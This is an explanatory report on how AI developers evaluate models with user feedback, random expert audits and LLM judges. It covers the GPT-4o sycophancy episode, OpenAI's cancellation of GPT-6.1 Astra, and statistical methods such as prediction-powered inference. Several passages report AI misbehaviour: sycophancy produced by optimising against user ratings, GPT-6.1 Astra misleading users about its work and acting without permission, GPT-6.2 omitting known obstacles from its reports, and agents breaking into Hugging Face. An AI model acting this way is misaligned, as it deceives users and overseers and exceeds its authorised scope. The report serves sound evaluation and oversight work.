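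In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then over-optimized against it. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-author of Gao and colleagues' over-optimization study, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone proud of a business plan is a poor judge of whether praise for it is deserved, as the experiments on flattering chatbots described earlier suggest.

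### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, although other results were good. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers.

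Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that models often feel odd and that the cause can be very hard to diagnose. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, for example, but its behavioural problems were minor compared with GPT-4o's. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and says researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling.

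A rule that blocked every release testers felt uneasy about would therefore also delay sound updates. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound updates. The rule would block 23 updates, 19 of them needlessly. It would be worthwhile only if releasing one faulty update did more harm than delaying about five sound ones.

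OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for its own testers. The GPT-4o episode shows that testers' vague unease can be right, but well-known cases are a poor guide to how often it is, because a company has little reason to write a post-mortem when it overrules its testers and nothing goes wrong.

The defence is weaker if OpenAI could have investigated before choosing between release and cancellation. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so an extra week of testing for each would have added only five weeks in total. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them. Targeted testing might still have missed the problem if the testers' concerns had led OpenAI to examine only style.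 But a false alarm would only have delayed the update briefly.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder writes that managers approved the release to prioritise engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Lambert rejects the idea that the flattery was intentional. He says leading staff who train model behaviour at several AI companies told him that user retention wasn't a concern in their work. These claims are compatible, since a company can choose a version partly because users return to it, even if the company didn't intend it to flatter them.

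### What OpenAI promised and what followed

Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. That version, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's post-mortem describes the restored version only as having more balanced responses.

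The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The newspaper doesn't attribute them specifically to HH, which was available for only a few days. The cases show why removing HH alone was not enough, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

The most important part of OpenAI's promise to let behavioural faults block a launch was that it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

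- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- explain even small updates and their known limitations.

Evidence suggests progress on testing. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. The planned tests for emotional reliance and the release notes on small updates, described earlier, also fit these promises. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether the alpha phase took place.

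OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality, an option it had proposed in April to give them more control. The company therefore still had a reason to favour models that people return to, though none of this shows that it broke its promise about launches.

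The promise to act on qualitative signals is the hardest to check, because if OpenAI dropped an update over testers' unease before announcing it, outsiders might never hear about it. The known decision to cancel a launch was based on a different kind of evidence.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to leave a task unfinished. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued without asking permission, and used outside tools when this could be risky.

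*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain as saying that it performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't name.

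In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had an impression they couldn't measure, and the available measurements supported release. In September 2026, OpenAI had identified specific faults and could compare the new model with its predecessor. It had introduced alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, which covered whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had no such baseline for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

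The faults of GPT-6.1 were also easier to verify. An evaluator can check a model's report that it ran a test against the log, while deciding whether praise is excessive depends more on judgement. The published accounts don't mention an A/B test of GPT-6.1, so there is no sign that OpenAI had to overrule enthusiastic users.

The circumstances had changed as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the company had just paused training of its most capable models after another incident. OpenAI said its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 was separate, but another agent that exceeded its instructions would have been especially damaging then. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a more capable model because of measured behavioural faults, but not what it would do if a few testers again disliked a model that users loved.

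A decline in behaviour doesn't always prevent a release. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. According to the accompanying safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Two months earlier, OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. The public accounts of that decision give no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was clearly better or OpenAI accepted a fault it had previously rejected.

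## How can audits and user signals be used to check each other?

A small random audit can measure how well a large stream of user signals tracks quality. The signals can make the audit's estimate more precise and help the developer choose which outputs experts should examine.

### Calibrating acceptance with a random audit

Suppose an assistant produces 100,000 outputs in a month and users accept 80 per cent of them. An expert examines 400 outputs chosen at random, without knowing which ones users accepted.

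| | Good | Bad | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 272 | 48 | 320 | 85% |
| Rejected | 28 | 52 | 80 | 35% |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 | 75% |

The audit's estimate of the share of good outputs is 75 per cent, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.2 percentage points. If the expert had examined only accepted outputs, the estimate would have been 85 per cent, which is right for the text users sent or saved but too high for the assistant as a whole. The expert would also have missed that 35 per cent of the rejected outputs were good.

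Scaled up to the whole month, the table implies that users accepted about 12,000 bad outputs and rejected about 7,000 good ones. Reducing the number of bad outputs that users accept requires a better model or more careful checking. Users may have rejected the good ones only because of bad timing or the wrong tone.

The 28 outputs that the expert passed but users rejected also help check the expert's judgment. Some users will have rejected them out of habit, but others may have known something that the rubric doesn't cover. If several users turned down accurate replies because the customer had already received the same answer twice, the rubric needs a criterion for repeated answers.

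Random audits are even more useful for thumbs ratings, because so few users leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a live product whose estimated quality was 34 per cent based on raw feedback and 83 per cent after correction. An audit of 100 random outputs would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, small enough to show which estimate was closer to the true quality.

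### Prediction-powered inference

The audit above ignores what users did with the other 99,600 outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use such information without trusting it. For an average, their formula is

estimate = mean signal over all outputs + mean of (expert verdict − signal) over audited outputs.

If acceptance and a good verdict each count as 1, this gives 0.80 + (0.75 − 0.80) = 0.75, or 75 per cent. The second term corrects the signal's bias, whatever its cause, provided the audited outputs are chosen at random. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to other quantities and to predictions from any machine-learning model.

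The standard error, for *n* audited outputs and *N* outputs in total, is approximately

√(variance of (verdict − signal)/*n* + variance of signal/*N*).

The second part is negligible here because *N* is so large. The difference between verdict and signal is −1 for the 48 bad outputs that users accepted, +1 for the 28 good ones they rejected, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.19 − 0.05² = 0.1875, the same as the variance of the verdicts alone (0.75 × 0.25). The standard error therefore stays at 2.2 points, so the 100,000 user decisions don't make the estimate more precise.

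An unlucky sample shows why. Suppose users accepted 340 of the 400 audited outputs, and 289 of those are good, along with 21 of the 60 rejected ones. The audit alone gives 310 out of 400, or 77.5 per cent, which is 2.5 points too high. The sample's acceptance rate is 85 per cent instead of 80, so the formula subtracts 5 points and gives 72.5 per cent. The correction is in the right direction but twice as large as it should be.

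Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the signal a weight λ:

estimate = mean audited verdict + λ × (mean signal over all outputs − mean signal over audited outputs).

A weight of 0 removes the signal from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. When the audit covers only a small part of the outputs, the best weight is the covariance of the verdict and the signal divided by the variance of the signal. For a yes-or-no signal such as acceptance, this equals the difference in the share of good outputs between the accepted and rejected groups. Here it is 0.85 − 0.35, or 0.5. In the unlucky sample, the developer would subtract 2.5 points and get 75 per cent.

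With this weight, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Reaching that precision with audits alone would take about 508 audits, so the users' decisions add as much precision as about 108 extra audits.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the condition under which the original version beats the audit alone. When the audited share is small, it is

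variance of signal < 2 × covariance of signal and verdict.

For acceptance, this means that the share of good outputs must be more than 50 points higher among accepted outputs than among rejected ones. In the invented case, the gap is exactly 50 points. For the retailer's clerks described earlier, it was only about 17 points, because 84 per cent of the drafts they accepted were good and so were two thirds of those they rejected. With signals like theirs, the original formula would make 400 audits only as informative as about 230. The tuned version would make them as informative as about 415, a gain that hardly justifies the extra work.

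The tuned version can still make the estimate worse when the audit is very small, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few verdicts. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, in which the signal helps only if its correlation with the verdict exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 20 audits the threshold is 0.24, so acceptance would help in the invented case, where its correlation is 0.46, but not in the clerks' case, where it is 0.19.

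Two other conditions are easier to break by accident. If experts audit whichever outputs come to their attention, neither version of the formula removes the resulting bias, nor does a simple average of their verdicts. The developer also shouldn't train a quality predictor on the audited outputs and then use the same verdicts to correct it. The predictor will look more accurate on those outputs than on the rest, which makes the margin of error too narrow. Even if a developer meets both conditions, the result estimates what the expert would have said about all 100,000 outputs, so it leaves out any faults the expert would have missed.

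### Uses in model evaluation

The same mathematics applies when the signal comes from an LLM judge or another automatic score instead of from users, as it does in most recent applications to language models.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between translation systems and tests it on six datasets from the field's annual competition. It shows that the share of human ratings a signal saves is roughly its squared correlation with those ratings. In the invented case, 0.46 squared is 0.21, which matches the saving from 508 audits to 400. For a comparison between two systems, the relevant correlation is between differences in score on the same sentence, so a metric that can tell easy sentences from hard ones but not good translations from bad ones would save little. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that tends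 to score worse translations higher can still help. The human ratings reveal the pattern, and the formula reverses it.

Savings may be modest when people's preferences are hard to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge pairs of answers from the voting site LMArena, and it agreed with the voters 68.34 per cent of the time. If there were no ties and each side won half the votes, that would mean a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of about 13 per cent. The researchers trained a second model to predict where the judge and the voters would agree, so they could filter the judge's labels.

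Voting sites raise another difficulty because they may use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area assumes a sampling plan that ignores earlier results. The paper extends the method to rankings in which sampling depends on those results.

These checks all depend on human verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preferences about presentation. Length corrections, like the one described earlier for leaderboards, therefore rest on an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test.

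### Placing audits where they tell most

An expert learns little from a draft whose quality is already nearly certain. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore audit uncertain cases more often and correct for it afterwards. The developer first predicts each verdict and sets the probability that an expert will examine the output, roughly in proportion to the likely size of the prediction's error. The estimate is then the average, over all outputs, of

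prediction + (verdict − prediction) / probability of audit,

where the second term is zero for outputs that nobody audited. An output with a 1 per cent chance of selection counts 100 times, because it stands for about 100 similar ones.

Disagreement between two signals is a convenient sign of uncertainty. Suppose an LLM judge also reviews the 100,000 outputs. The table compares 400 purely random audits with a plan that audits 1 per cent of the outputs on which the signals disagree and 0.25 per cent of the rest.

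| Users and judge | Outputs | Share good | Random audits | Targeted audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 70,000 | 95% | 280 | 175 |
| Disagree | 20,000 | 40% | 80 | 200 |
| Both disapprove | 10,000 | 5% | 40 | 25 |

If the developer predicts each verdict from the shares in the table, random audits give a standard error of about 1.5 points and targeted audits about 1.4. Without any signals, the expert would need about 870 audits to match the random result and about 940 to match the targeted one. Most of the improvement over 508 therefore comes from adding the judge rather than from targeting the audits. Zrnic and Candès report much larger reductions in the number of labels needed, over 80 per cent in one case, but their data came from opinion polls, a census and protein research.

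Targeting also makes the audit less likely to find faults that both the users and the judge miss, and the standard error doesn't reflect this. The users and the judge both approve about 3,500 of the bad outputs. The random audit would find about 14 of these, and the targeted audit only about 9. A developer who stopped auditing cases where the users and the judge agree would find none, and would have no way to correct the estimate for them.

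Giving some outputs a very low chance of selection is almost as bad as giving them none, because a single bad one can then shift the estimate a lot. Under the targeted plan, finding one bad output that both signals approved lowers the estimated quality by about 0.4 points. If the developer had given such outputs a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, finding one would lower the estimate by 9.5 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that targeted sampling can produce noisier estimates when it relies on poor uncertainty scores, and that models' uncertainty is hard to measure.

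High-stakes cases also need extra audits, because a random sample may include very few of them. If 500 of the 100,000 outputs concern medication doses, a random audit of 400 would include about two. Adding more would do little to improve an estimate of average quality, since dose messages make up only 0.5 per cent of the total. But the developer can select each dose message for audit with a probability of 20 per cent, examine about 100, and count each one as five outputs in the overall average. Even if all 100 are sound, the failure rate among dose messages could still be as high as about 3 per cent by the rule of three, so it may be better to check every one of the most dangerous outputs.

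This requires the developer to set each draft's probability of selection before any are chosen. A senior colleague who picks drafts that look suspicious may find many faults, but nobody can work out how many ordinary drafts each selected draft represents.

### Recalibrating after an update

Calibration describes how one group of users reacted to one version of a model. Training the model on a signal changes its outputs, often in ways that make the old calibration wrong.

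Suppose the developer trains the assistant on acceptance, and the acceptance rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Under the old calibration, in which 85 per cent of accepted outputs and 35 per cent of rejected ones are good, quality would have risen from 75 to 80 per cent. A new random audit of 400 outputs instead finds that 270 of the 360 accepted outputs and 14 of the 40 rejected ones are good. This puts true quality at about 71 per cent, a fall of about 4 points.

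Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make this check routine in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They calibrate a cheap score on a small sample of trusted labels. They then take another small trusted sample for each new model, group of users or period, and test whether the average gap between the trusted labels and the score's predictions is zero. If it isn't, the developer must recalibrate or stop making claims about the new version's level of quality. In the example, the gap is −9 points, about three times its standard error. With 100 audits instead of 400, the test would miss a gap of this size about half the time.

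Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena and five versions of a system. The calibration held for three new versions but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, and a deliberately unhelpful model is easy to catch. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but gives little evidence of how well it would detect a model that had gradually become more flattering.

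LLM judges need the same check, even when two models answer identical questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge by the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3 12B. Its scores on mathematics questions were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In biology, applying one model's calibration to both could make the more accurate model appear worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out the true difference between them.

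Frequent updates make full recalibration impractical. At the retailer's pace of fifty drafts an afternoon, 400 audits take eight afternoons, while Cursor can replace its coding agent every five hours. A developer that updates this often could audit 20 random outputs a day and pool the results. After a month it would have about 600 verdicts, enough to show that acceptance had become a less reliable sign of quality but not which update was responsible.

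### Three working arrangements

GitHub evaluates new models for Copilot's code completions in three layers. In the first, it runs the model on simulated tasks in existing projects, inserts the suggestions and measures how often the code builds and passes its tests. This catches errors such as "dataet" for "dataset". Code that works may still not be what programmers want, so an LLM judge also scores the completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

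In the second layer, programmers at GitHub and partner firms use models side by side in their real work and comment on readability, trust and "taste". Experts in particular programming languages also take part, which GitHub says improves quality and style. The third layer is an A/B test, and GitHub releases a model only if it produces statistically significant improvements in live use.

Each layer of GitHub's evaluation can catch problems that another misses. An expert can object to clumsy code that passes its tests, and an A/B test can show that a model experts like is too slow. But each layer filters candidates rather than calibrating the next layer's measure. GitHub's account doesn't describe experts examining a random sample of the completions that users accepted and rejected, which would show how far a 12 per cent rise in acceptance reflects better quality.

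Cursor's regression tests, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, include the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. A model passes these tests if there is no evidence that it is worse, whereas GitHub's A/B test requires evidence that it is better.

The absence of a significant drop means little if the test is small. With standard errors of 1.9 points for each of two versions, a true drop of 3 points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of 40 updates lowered quality by 0.2 points, the total loss would be 8 points, although no update would look noticeably worse than the one before. Comparing every candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous one, would expose the decline.

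In the third arrangement, an expert reviews every output before anyone else sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a mathematics question wrong, the platform randomly assigned the conversation to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. One of 17 qualified teachers supervised each LearnLM conversation, approving messages they would have been happy to send themselves and editing or rewriting the rest to meet that standard.

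The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages unchanged, or 76.4 per cent including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. These rates are better evidence than most acceptance figures because the tutors knew the subject, had the answer in front of them and were responsible for what they sent.

The reasons for the edits show that a rejected draft isn't necessarily faulty. In 44.3 per cent of the edits, the tutor adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5 per cent changed the tone. An auditor who checked only the mathematics would have passed many of these drafts.

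After the trial, the supervising tutors reviewed the edited and rewritten messages and found no harmful content and five factual errors. The report gives the error rate as 0.1 per cent of all 3,617 drafts, but the review it describes covered only the 926 that tutors had changed, where the rate was 0.5 per cent. Any error that a tutor missed during a lesson would be among the other 2,691, so the review did not test how well the tutors checked the drafts. Independent teachers could have tested this by reviewing a random sample of the approved messages. The tutors may well have missed very little, but 82 per cent of them said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it helped them support several pupils at once, which also divided their attention.

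The trial also had a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the messages. Pupils who had worked with supervised LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, against 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM may have made no difference, but a large loss is unlikely. The result applies only to LearnLM with a tutor correcting a quarter of its messages.

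### Comparing release rules

A developer with both audits and user signals needs a rule for acting on them. It can combine them in a weighted score, require each to reach a set minimum, or let expert testers veto a release despite good results.

Suppose the current assistant has an audited quality of 75 per cent and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. The weighted rule averages the two figures, and a candidate is released if its average is above the current assistant's 77.5. The separate minimums are 75 per cent for audited quality and 80 per cent for acceptance. The veto applies to candidates that pass the weighted rule.

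| Candidate | Quality | Acceptance | Testers uneasy? | Weighted score | Separate minimums | Weighted score with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters users | 71% | 90% | No | Release | Block | Release |
| More accurate but blunt | 82% | 78% | No | Release | Block | Release |
| Has a serious fault that nobody measured | 77% | 82% | Yes | Release | Release | Block |
| Sound but unfamiliar | 78% | 83% | Yes | Release | Release | Block |

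With equal weights, a 10-point rise in acceptance can offset a loss of almost 10 points in quality, so the flattering candidate passes the weighted rule. Separate minimums prevent that trade but also block the blunt candidate, which would have been a clear improvement. The developer could avoid this by setting the minimum for acceptance below the current level, since a brusque answer usually does less harm than a wrong one.

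Chance also affects whether a candidate meets a minimum. With a standard error of 1.9 points, a candidate whose true quality is one point above the minimum would fail about 30 per cent of the time, and a candidate one point below it would pass about as often. Each added minimum makes it more likely that a sound candidate will be blocked. A sound candidate with a 5 per cent chance of failing each of ten independent tests has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one.

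Of these rules, only a veto by testers can stop a fault nobody has measured, and it could have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a veto also blocks models that are merely unfamiliar, and it doesn't stop a flattering model if the testers enjoy the flattery too.

A developer can combine these rules, for example by setting firm minimum standards for audited quality and severe faults, using a weighted score to choose among the candidates that pass, and responding to a tester's objection with a targeted audit instead of an automatic block.
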